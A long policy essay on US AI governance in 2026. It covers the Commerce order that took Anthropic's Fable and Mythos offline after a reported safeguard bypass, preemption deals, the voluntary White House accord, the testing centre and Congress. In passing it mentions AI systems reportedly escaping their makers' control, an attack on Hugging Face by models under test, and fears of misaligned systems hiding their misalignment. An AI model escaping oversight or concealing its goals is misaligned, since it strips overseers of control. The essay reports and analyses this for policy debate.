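Officials say they acted because Fable was dangerous. Sacks said the bypass gave people the use of a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Some facts support him. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so it had little reason to invent a problem. Axios, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that at least five other companies also called officials that Thursday evening or Friday morning. Officials were already nervous because Anthropic had given a global telecoms company access to Mythos, and the White House said that company had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic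 says it withdrew the access without being threatened. The government also soon asked OpenAI to hold back its own model.

But the danger seems smaller on closer examination. Katie Moussouris, a security expert and the only outsider known to have seen Amazon's report, concluded that Fable had done nothing that Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 couldn't do. Defenders of the government replied that a failed safeguard is alarming even if no harm follows, since the next person to get past it might do worse. That would be a good argument if the safeguard had failed, but Mowshowitz thinks it hadn't, because Fable is meant to fix software. To settle the matter, he proposed testing whether people using the bypass could find serious flaws that they couldn't find with the other models. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

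The way officials made the decision is also open to criticism. Miles Brundage noted that none of the early reporting described specialists from the Commerce testing centre or the NSA as involved. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the measure and that none had to. Commerce applied the measure to all foreigners, which also shut out the British institute that had helped to test the safeguards.

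The evidence for a clash of personalities comes mostly from officials. They told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". They complained that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. The company denied this, as did the journalist Ashlee Vance, who was reporting from its headquarters that day. Officials also objected that the security expert Anthropic brought in to support its case was a "radical Democrat". One source suggested that the remedy might be a change of attitude, so that everyone felt "safe, secure and happy".

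Others suspect that the government used the bypass to gain power over a company it disliked. Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive, boasting that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out of its building. *The Economist*, which Mowshowitz quotes, suggested that export controls might have been a convenient way to target the company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* was more cautious, noting that Commerce had encouraged such speculation by not publishing its order or its reasons.

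If officials had wanted to use the controls to win the Pentagon dispute, however, they would probably have demanded concessions on military contracts before lifting them. Lutnick's reported conditions include no such demand, and a White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated. The White House had also led the effort to repair relations with Anthropic that spring, which it probably would not have done if it were planning to act against the company.

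The most likely explanation is that officials really feared a security problem they didn't understand well, and that their dislike of Anthropic's leaders made them act faster and more harshly. The best evidence that dislike played a part is that GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, even though it could reportedly do the same thing without any bypass. Officials did make a request to OpenAI, but they discussed it with the company before its launch, whereas they sent Anthropic an order after its model was already out.

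### What advocates made of it

Some advocates saw good news in the directive. For years, people had told them that no American government would stop a profitable AI product on safety grounds, least of all one opposed to regulation. Mowshowitz thought the directive was stupid and unjustified, but saw a possible benefit in that nobody could now say "the government will never do" this. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* similarly concluded that if the executive could block a model because of its hacking ability, it could also forbid other hazardous activities, such as fully automating AI development.

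That inference goes too far, because the precedent is better evidence that officials are willing to act than that they can stop the most dangerous work. Commerce stopped people from using two finished models, but it left Opus 4.8 on sale and did not restrict anyone's research. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that the government had not shown it could restrict models that a company uses only internally, and that a developer could modify a model slightly and rename it. To prevent a company from automating its research, officials would need to know what was happening inside the company. A control on releases would not have prevented the following month's attack on Hugging Face, which came from models that OpenAI was testing.

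Other readers feared that the directive had encouraged developers to hide their work. One expected companies to build quietly and release their models during a change of government, when nobody was watching. Another answered that developers had always had a reason for secrecy, since any functioning state would try to control such powerful technology, but had chosen publicity anyway, partly to raise money. They still have that reason for publicity, so a general move to secrecy seems unlikely. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe a narrower and more plausible danger. A developer that finds its next model could help someone make a biological weapon might hesitate to tell the government, because nothing obliges it to and it has seen what happened to Anthropic.

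Most of the legal and policy analysts objected to the lack of a standard. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented and asked Commerce to publish what the threat was, how a company could remove it and whether other models had the same weakness. The Brennan Center warned that donors and other people close to Trump could sway decisions about individual models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspected that passing such a review depended at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety.

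Foreign governments had a different worry, that the US could cut off their access to AI. Just Security's essay on Washington's missing safety playbook cites a presidential memorandum of 5 June that told security agencies to make sure no company could cut off an AI system they depended on. A week later, the government made Anthropic cut off US allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a country that relies on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight".

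A few critics blamed Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company which describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. He has a point about how officials became frightened, but punishing developers for honest warnings would be a poor rule. OpenAI talked about GPT-5.5 differently, but that did not make the model any less capable of the disputed task.

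Anthropic wrote in its statement on 12 June that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay calling for compulsory tests by qualified third parties and for protection against political favouritism. The company could not be neutral about the order, but it had asked for these limits before the outage.

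Mowshowitz thought the company should have taken Fable down anyway when officials asked. He wanted companies to be in the habit of switching a model off first and arguing afterwards, because a government might one day have a good reason to ask. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vague warning has a 2% chance of reflecting a real emergency, and that ignoring a real one would do 100 times as much harm as a few days offline. If those few days count as 1 unit of harm, complying prevents an expected 2 units and causes 1. But if ready compliance encouraged officials to make three more baseless demands, it would cause 4 units, and the company would do better to refuse. His advice is therefore sound only if something discourages baseless demands, such as a duty to publish evidence within a few days.

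### Whether to help build a process

Advocates who refuse to help design a review of frontier models don't stop officials from using the powers they already have, as the directive showed. But a voluntary process is unlikely to restrain those officials either. Ball thought the administration saw the release of Fable as a move against it, even though the new review didn't yet exist for Anthropic to use. Even if the review had existed, Commerce could still have sent its letter. Helping to build a voluntary process may give officials better information and a habit of asking experts, but only a statute can displace their existing powers, and only if Congress makes the statutory process the only way to restrict a release, except in brief emergencies.

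Advocates should therefore check which powers any bill takes away from officials as well as which it gives them. Lawyers now dispute whether Commerce has the power that the House's bill on remote access would give it. If the bill became law without standards for using that power, the next directive would be just as arbitrary and much harder to challenge. The AI Kill Switch Act deserves the same scrutiny. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

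The failures in June suggest some specific provisions:

- Technical staff, such as those at the Commerce testing centre, should have to make a written finding before officials restrict a model, or within days in an emergency.
- Officials should have to check whether comparable models can do the same thing, and treat them alike if they can.
- An emergency suspension should lapse after a short period unless officials renew it with reasons.
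- Developers should have to report dangerous abilities, including those of models they use only internally, and should not be worse off for reporting than for keeping quiet.

The executive could do some of this without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once Commerce knows which technical features concern it, it could publish a control on any model with those features, using a category in its existing rules for newly controlled items. Developers would then at least know the threshold in advance. But the executive could withdraw this rule as easily as it withdrew Biden's, and it would still be unclear whether using a model counts as an export.

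Leicht and Phillips-Robins think someone should build civilian expertise in the meantime. If officials have nobody else to turn to in the next emergency, they will rely on the intelligence agencies and the military, which tend towards secrecy. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also argue that Mythos was a fairly easy case, because companies could patch their software within weeks. Vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take much longer, and a developer can't recall a model once it has published the weights.

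There is no sign that anyone consulted the testing centre before Commerce sent the letter, but its staff helped decide which fixes were enough for the models to return. The June dispute therefore suggests that a researcher who joins the government under the present arrangements is more likely to shorten the next shutdown than to prevent it.

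## What bargaining has obtained

Advocates who want to prevent the next shutdown need officials to accept rules, and officials who dislike rules will usually want something in return. In 2025 Dean Ball and Anton Leicht each proposed limiting states' power over AI in exchange for federal safety rules for frontier models. Congress never passed such a deal. The White House has since signed a voluntary accord with six companies, and the Commerce Department's testing centre has survived two name changes, but it is unclear how much bargaining contributed to either outcome.

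### What makes a bargain credible

A bargain needs something that each side wants, people who can deliver it, and a reason for both sides to keep their word afterwards.

What each side wants from a deal depends on what it would have without one. Officials won't make concessions for something they expect to get anyway, and advocates shouldn't either. A safety rule that a state already enforces is worth little to advocates as a federal concession unless they think they might otherwise lose it.

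Both sides have trouble delivering what they promise. In May 2026, Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent could promise to support a testing order, but they couldn't promise that Trump would sign it, and David Sacks stopped it with a telephone call. On the advocates' side, a non-profit that drops its opposition to a bill can't stop other groups from fighting it.

The hardest part of bargaining is making a promise last. Suppose officials offer a testing programme if advocates help Congress to pass preemption, and the programme draws complaints from companies. The officials have a good reason to make the promise while they still need the advocates' help. Once preemption is law, it stays in force whether or not the programme continues, so they can drop the programme to end the complaints. Only their reputation for keeping promises might stop them. But if the law provided that preemption would lapse whenever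 the programme stopped, they would have a reason to continue the programme for as long as they valued preemption more than an end to the complaints.

If advocates make a concession they can't take back in exchange for a promise that officials can withdraw, the officials lose their only reason to keep it. A safer arrangement is for both sides to deliver at the same time, or in stages small enough that either can stop if the other does.

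Even if a deal puts preemption of state laws and a federal safety duty in one statute, a president can still neglect the duty. The duty usually needs an agency to enforce it, and a hostile executive can leave that agency without staff or instructions. Preemption would still take effect, because a company sued under a state law can raise it in court without help from officials. Advocates would therefore need a clause that makes preemption depend on a working federal programme, or one that lets others, such as state attorneys general, enforce the duty.

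### The trade that Ball and Leicht proposed

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on almost all state regulation of AI. Its supporters later cut it to five years, added exceptions and tied it to federal money for broadband. The Senate still struck it out on 1 July (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*), by 99 votes to 1 (Bullock, 2025, *AI Federalism*). The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them. Bullock concluded that any new attempt would probably have to include real federal AI policy, because an ordinary bill then needed seven Democratic votes in the Senate. This seemed to give safety advocates some bargaining power.

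Ball, who had by then left the White House, published a draft law that autumn in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. Its main terms were:

- Developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for severe risks and reduce them.
- Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a specification of how they intend the model to behave, with an annex on any changes they make for children.
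- For three years, states could not enact laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health.
- States could still apply their general laws to AI, including those on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy, and could regulate how people such as therapists and teachers use it.

The preemption would expire after three years, but the duties to publish would be permanent. In this respect, the terms were unusually good for safety advocates, who would have kept their gains after the states got their powers back.

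Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, supported the idea but thought Ball's proposal gave safety advocates too little. Ball's main offer to them was to put much of SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, into federal law. The advocates already had SB 53, and Leicht saw little danger of their losing it. He thought they would need at least light testing before release, or some minimal regulation of the developers as companies. In return, they would have to accept preemption that covered more subjects than the safety rules did.

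Leicht wanted a deal quickly because he thought both camps were about to lose influence. He predicted that as voters began to worry about jobs and children, politicians would write laws about those issues and cut frontier safety clauses first when a bill needed a few more votes. He also feared Leading the Future, a political fund that the venture firm a16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had started with $100 million. It could warn congressional offices that it might spend heavily against any politician who kept talking to safety groups. He expected AI to be too partisan for careful work on frontier models by the time a new Congress met in January 2027.

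Bullock argues that Congress should preempt state laws only on subjects that its own rules address, which rules out Leicht's terms. Under this principle, a federal law protecting AI whistleblowers could replace its state equivalents, but a law on frontier safety would not justify stopping states from regulating self-driving cars. Congress has sometimes forbidden state rules without replacing them, as when it deregulated airlines in 1978, but even then it overrode only state laws on rates, routes and services. States went on regulating pilots' licences and liability for damaged luggage.

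Bullock also doubts that anyone can divide AI regulation between Washington and the states so early. Cities regulated electricity first, states took over from 1907, and Congress began regulating the interstate trade only in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on it. This is a strong argument against a ten-year moratorium but a weaker one against Ball's draft, which would have returned the question to Congress after three years. Bullock called the draft a good starting point.

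A bigger problem was that AI safety advocates could withdraw only their own opposition. Child-safety groups and labour unions had also helped to defeat the moratorium, and Ball's draft would have stopped states from making developers change their systems to address mental health and discrimination. Campaigners on those issues would have lost something and had no reason to care about frontier testing.

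Leicht knew they would lose trust by doing this. He suggested that groups with close ties to the coalition might "voice mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they weren't fighting the deal. This would be worse than the silence that some advocates already keep around officials, because it would deceive allies about whether they still had the groups' support. It might also fail, since any congressional aide who heard the private message could repeat it.

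Republican leaders tried to get preemption without offering anything in return. On 20 November 2025 they made a last-minute attempt to add it to the annual defence bill. Trump publicly asked for a single federal standard, but by early December Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) described Congress as increasingly unlikely to pass one. The attempt failed, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead.

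The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to sue states, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The Justice Department created the task force in January, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*. The order also told officials to identify state laws to challenge, and to restrict federal money, including the broadband grants, for states that didn't comply, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that the order exempted child-safety laws, and that observers thought the order might discourage states from passing new laws even if courts ruled that it couldn't override state laws.

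Trump got the threat of preemption without giving advocates anything in return. But refusing to trade hurt him too, because he had not got preemption itself and a later president can revoke the order.

The trade came closest to being revived in 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act. It would have authorised $100 million for the Commerce testing centre and required frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, though not to follow the auditor's advice. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that most Democrats thought the draft's preemption clause too broad, which all but ended the bill's chances in that Congress. Bullock and Leicht had disagreed over the same question of how far preemption should reach beyond the new federal rules.

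Leicht's urgency looks less justified than it did. Writing before Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, he saw no obvious way for frontier safety to become a public concern, and didn't think warning shots would be enough. By October 2026 states had begun to require safety plans and reports of critical incidents, and Illinois had required audits, partly because of recent breaches by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A broad deal in 2025 might have prevented some of those laws. But Congress had given officials no procedure for testing frontier models when Mythos appeared, and Leicht's version of the deal might have provided one, though he admitted that Congress might well not pass it.

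The November election may have made a trade more feasible, because each side can now block what the other wants. Republicans will need at least 16 Democratic votes to get preemption through the new Senate, and Democrats will need either Trump's signature on a safety law or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Democrats may still be unwilling to offer preemption to a president they distrust, and they would have good reason to insist that it lapse if he did not keep his side of the deal.

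### The accord of 29 September 2026

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House listed in December as SpaceX. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main clauses. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the president's task force agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) lists.

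| Subject | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
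| Outside auditor | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also promised to meet and agree on standards and best practices. They wrote that they would carry out the controls and audits whether or not the law required them, and that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

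The accord sets no penalty for a company that does none of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also provides no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. In October Jay Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might bring a case against a company that announced an audit and never held one. But it would be using its existing powers, and the penalty would be for the false announcement rather than for failing to hold the audit.

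The audit clause comes closer than any other in the accord to what advocates have asked for, but it has a serious gap. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that every control works even if the controls are too weak. Public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires those audits, sets standards for them and has a regulator inspect the auditors. The signatories have agreed to nothing comparable, and no clause in the accord limits the pace of development.

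The order of the deadlines is a smaller problem. Companies must hire auditors a month before they must settle their minimum standards, and their board committees are to review compliance by the day the standards are due. Some committees will probably have no finished audit to discuss at their first meeting. Still, dates make it easier for outsiders to notice a failure. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the December meeting gave the agreement more "heft" but still called it nonbinding.

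Mark Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, called the accord a significant positive step. Advocates of outside oversight, several from civil-rights and legal groups, were much less impressed. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* quotes Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, who thinks letting companies police their own models, without a clear role for government testers, weakens independent checks. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what government testing is for if the largest companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. AP notes that companies can limit what these evaluators see and can dismiss them. The task force put Sacks in charge of its study of AI risks, which will not reassure people who want the accord to become law.

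President Biden had obtained similar voluntary pledges from 16 companies by July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). His version asked companies to share details of their models with government testers, whereas Trump's sends the reports to each company's own directors. Trump's version is also more specific about audits and boards, and follows incidents that make the subject harder to ignore.

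Engagement probably deserves only a little of the credit for the accord. AP reports that Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, and that he made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned. This suggests that incidents and public fear made him want some agreement. The companies had their own reasons to sign. They wanted customers to trust them, many already had internal safety teams, and a voluntary audit is easier to accept than a compulsory one.

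Dario Amodei had also proposed review by independent experts in his essay 17 days earlier, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with his call to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have hired outside evaluators without the White House. The accord may have changed more at Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had urged Trump to regulate lightly. If engagement made a difference, it probably shaped the accord's contents by giving officials a ready-made idea when they wanted something to announce. But Amodei made his proposal in public, and Trump attacked him for the essay, so any success would be due as much to speaking openly as to having access to officials.

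Neither side conceded much in the accord. The companies can stop their audits, and the president can take back anything he gave them. Safety groups outside the companies didn't sign it and have no obligations under it. They can use it in Congress, where the FRONTIER Act contains many of the same principles. If a signatory opposes the bill, they can ask why it objects to a duty it has already accepted in writing.

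The companies may come to want a law. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that they could raise antitrust concerns by meeting to set common standards, and plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development. Congress could protect the companies from such suits, but a one-page accord with the president probably can't.

### The testing centre under three names

The Commerce Department's testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Biden created through his 2023 AI order. According to the German Marshall Fund, its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told partner scientists in March 2025 to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of members. When Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise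 of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*.

The centre kept most of the institute's work. It would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, test their models for dangerous abilities and help to write standards. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same". But the department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples did not include loss of human control, which many advocates fear most. The department also told staff to resist foreign regulation of American technology.

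In May 2026 the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them of unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models were capable of without them. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. This was very good access for a small office with no power to compel anyone.

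The White House then began to restrict the centre. Officials told it within weeks to take down the announcement of those agreements, and Sean Cairncross was among those behind the June ban on publishing its assessments, as Hindustan Times reported. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing, and were annoyed that the June order gave a new group work that the centre already did. Chris Fall, who became director after the White House removed Collin Burns, resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, who already ran the centre's parent agency, became acting director.

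The centre has little money. AP puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, adds half of a two-year loan and gets $15 million, a little over a sixth of the British figure. Transformer still rates the centre's technical staff among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI.

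The American centre has good staff but not much influence. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the Commerce Department forced the model offline in June, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. Transformer also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in documents published that summer about their latest models, credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The American testers may have reported flaws privately, but the ban on publishing means the public can't tell.

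In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They were to report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. Six months earlier, Lutnick had apparently invited the two men to help manage the centre. By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November AP described informal reporting to a White House office. This is probably part of the same arrangement, though AP relied on two unnamed former officials and did not identify the office.

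Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to Trump might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. The centre's trouble in June was that decision-makers could ignore it, and a tester who reports directly to Cairncross is harder to ignore. But Cairncross is also one of the officials who stopped the centre from publishing, and an informal arrangement leaves no clear record of who changed a finding or why. Nobody has reported such a change, but outsiders would find it very hard to detect one.

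It is unclear whether advocates' cooperation kept the centre's technical capacity alive. Officials decided to keep the centre in 2025, ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the model can't explain their decision. Anthropic had asked them to keep it that spring. But the companies also wanted a single office to deal with, and the administration wanted someone to assess Chinese models, so the centre might have survived without any requests from safety groups.

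Advocates and researchers deserve more credit for the quality of the centre's staff. A president can order an office to stay open but can't make good researchers work there. If everyone who worried about severe AI risks had left in January 2025, the centre would probably still exist but would be worse at its job. The quality of the staff is the clearest benefit of engagement in the centre's history. It came from technical service, and the researchers who stayed didn't have to bargain with anyone or praise the president.

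The developers contributed the models, partly for their own reasons. OpenAI may value good testing, and it may also prefer a familiar civilian office to security agencies that could delay its releases. Hindustan Times reports that the company lobbied officials in June to preserve the centre's power and publicly asked for the centre to have more resources, but the lobbying didn't restore publication.

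Cooperation therefore preserved the centre's ability to test, but the centre has little influence over what officials do with the results. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the centre in law and raise its budget to $20 million, which would make it harder for a president to abolish. Transformer reports that the bill would let the centre continue roughly its current work, so the law might not increase its influence much.

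The developers have bargaining power that the safety groups lacked in 2025. Officials want to see unreleased models, and a developer that shares one can withhold the next. OpenAI or Anthropic could offer continued testing on condition that the centre publishes a summary of each result, without details that would help an attacker. If officials stopped publishing, the company could stop sharing. The government would then know less about the most dangerous models, at some loss to the public, and the company would risk the kind of treatment that Anthropic received in June. That risk may help to explain why OpenAI argued for the centre but isn't known to have threatened to withhold a model.

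## Congress, the states and public pressure

Most safety groups have no unreleased model to withhold, so they can't bargain with officials as OpenAI or Anthropic could. They can take their case to Congress, the states and the voters without the White House's goodwill. But officials may hold such campaigns against advocates who are trying to work with the administration.

### The votes needed to get past a veto

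The Associated Press counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate, including two senators who only caucus with the party (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). Democrats have at least 259 House seats and Republicans at least 173 (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). Three House races were still open in early December. Minnesota was due to certify a recount on 8 December, and Louisiana was due to hold two runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026).

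| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Senate override of a veto | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| House override of a veto | 290 | at least 259 | up to 31 |

These figures assume that every member votes and that no Democrat defects. If Democrats win all three open races, they will need only 28 House Republicans for an override. An override is harder in the Senate because a quarter of Republicans there would have to defy the president, compared with fewer than a fifth in the House.

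Democrats will also decide what comes to a vote, which the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, has done until now. AI bills will have to compete for time with a 100-day agenda that, according to The Korea Times, covers the cost of living, health insurance and investigations of the administration. Democrats disagree about what an AI law should do. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release, according to The National Law Review. Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence.

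Trump said before the election that he would "become Mr. Veto" but that "at some point we'll probably make deals" (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). Sanders thinks Trump might be persuaded on AI safety because "he changes his mind every day" (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026). Trump's handling of the testing order in the spring fits that description, but he could change his mind again after making a deal.

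### Four ways round the veto

Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, proposed four things that Congress could do without overcoming Trump's resistance to binding AI rules.

The first is to pass measures that both parties already like, some of which he thinks could win 70 to 90 votes in the Senate. He suggests tighter chip controls and a law against lax security at AI companies, since China may be stealing their model weights. He is less sure about whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reports and "kill switches". The security law could be the most ambitious of these, because it might bar companies from training more powerful models until they had fixed their security. That would be a conditional pause, which even senators angry about Chinese theft might vote against.

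The Senate has voted by large majorities on AI, most clearly when it rejected the moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously. On 9 November 2026 senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits and the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the second vote was procedural, and neither vote would have required a developer to do anything about a dangerous model.

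Wiblin's second route is must-pass legislation, such as the annual defence bill. Members of the outgoing Congress are already trying this with chip controls, after the scandal over Jensen Huang's affair. Their proposals include location trackers on some chips and more congressional oversight of exports. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war. This is a little too confident, since Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him, which it would be much less likely to do for a standalone AI bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance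 of passing.

Wiblin would use a must-pass bill to get proper funding for the Commerce testing centre. But as long as officials forbid the centre to publish, more money would mainly give them better private information. Congress could make publication a condition of the funding. Advocates' opponents can use must-pass bills too, as Republican leaders tried to do in 2025 when they sought to put preemption into the defence bill.

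The third route, which Wiblin considers the least important, is for senators to question and block nominees. If every Republican supports a nominee, the White House will still need six Democrats and the vice president's casting vote. But the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force are already in their posts, so this gives senators little influence over them unless somebody leaves.

The last route is for Congress to hold hearings and demand information, which doesn't require the president's signature. Wiblin wants company executives to say under oath what they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have hidden any embarrassing safety tests. The National Law Review reports that House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

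Hearings could help people who work inside the government. A committee can ask for the assessments that the testing centre is no longer allowed to publish, so the centre's findings might reach the public without a tester having to leak them. The White House could refuse to hand over the assessments, but it would have to do so openly.

AI hearings risk looking like one more attack on Trump. Robert Garcia, the Democrat expected to lead the House Oversight Committee, responded to the election result with "LAWYER UP", and the White House has claimed that some of the planned investigations may amount to "blatant criminality". A separate AI committee might keep AI apart from the inquiries into the president's finances. But Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

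### Preparing for a shock

Wiblin doesn't think these routes are enough. He wants to slow the race while models are around human level, so that developers have time to test them and check their work. He thinks that without that time, companies will more likely than not build superintelligent systems that are misaligned and able to hide it. He sees no supermajority in Congress for rules strong enough to slow the race.

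His urgency depends on his view that AI may be able to do AI research by itself as early as 2027. If he is right, modest laws won't have time to build on each other. Someone who expects this ability a decade later could reasonably settle for incident reports now and an audit law in 2029.

Wiblin guesses that Trump or Congress will move only after something at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation. He therefore wants some people to draft good laws now, so that they are ready in the days after such an event. He expects the legislators who act then to know less about AI than those who work on it today, and the public to be much angrier. People may want to punish the companies, and he thinks the better-informed groups will rally around the slogan "ban superintelligence".

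Sanders has written a bill that would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, suspend advanced AI development until regulators set safety requirements, and allow long prison sentences for executives, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. He plans to reintroduce it in January.

The June export controls support Wiblin's advice to prepare, because they showed how a frightened government acts when it has no procedure to follow. But his plan depends on a disaster bad enough to change the president's mind and mild enough to leave time to pass a law, and advocates can't arrange such a disaster and shouldn't want to.

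### State laws

Until Congress acts, Wiblin wants California to take "big steps immediately". Most leading American developers are based in the state and sell the same models everywhere, so its rules can affect users around the world.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, and Illinois has gone further by requiring audits. But SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so a developer can comply with it and still build a dangerous model.

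The election made more state laws likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats now hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and took full control of six more states. They also won the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Georgia, which matters because state laws usually depend on an attorney general willing to enforce them.

Congress is now much less likely to preempt these laws, because Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed, according to The National Law Review. The executive can still sue states and withhold federal money until January 2029, and a smaller state may not be able to afford years in court. A later Congress could also preempt all of the state laws.

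Campaigns for state AI laws can harm advocates who deal with the White House. Anthropic's support for California's rules was part of its quarrel with David Sacks. But the White House values federal preemption only because states keep passing laws. An advocate who wants to trade preemption for a federal safety law therefore depends on other people's campaigns in California and New York, even if those campaigns annoy the officials the advocate is negotiating with.

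### What voters say and what campaigns spend

In an NBC News exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk. Crowell & Moring give an overall figure of 56%. Because the question combined the two subjects, the results don't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those who feared extinction.

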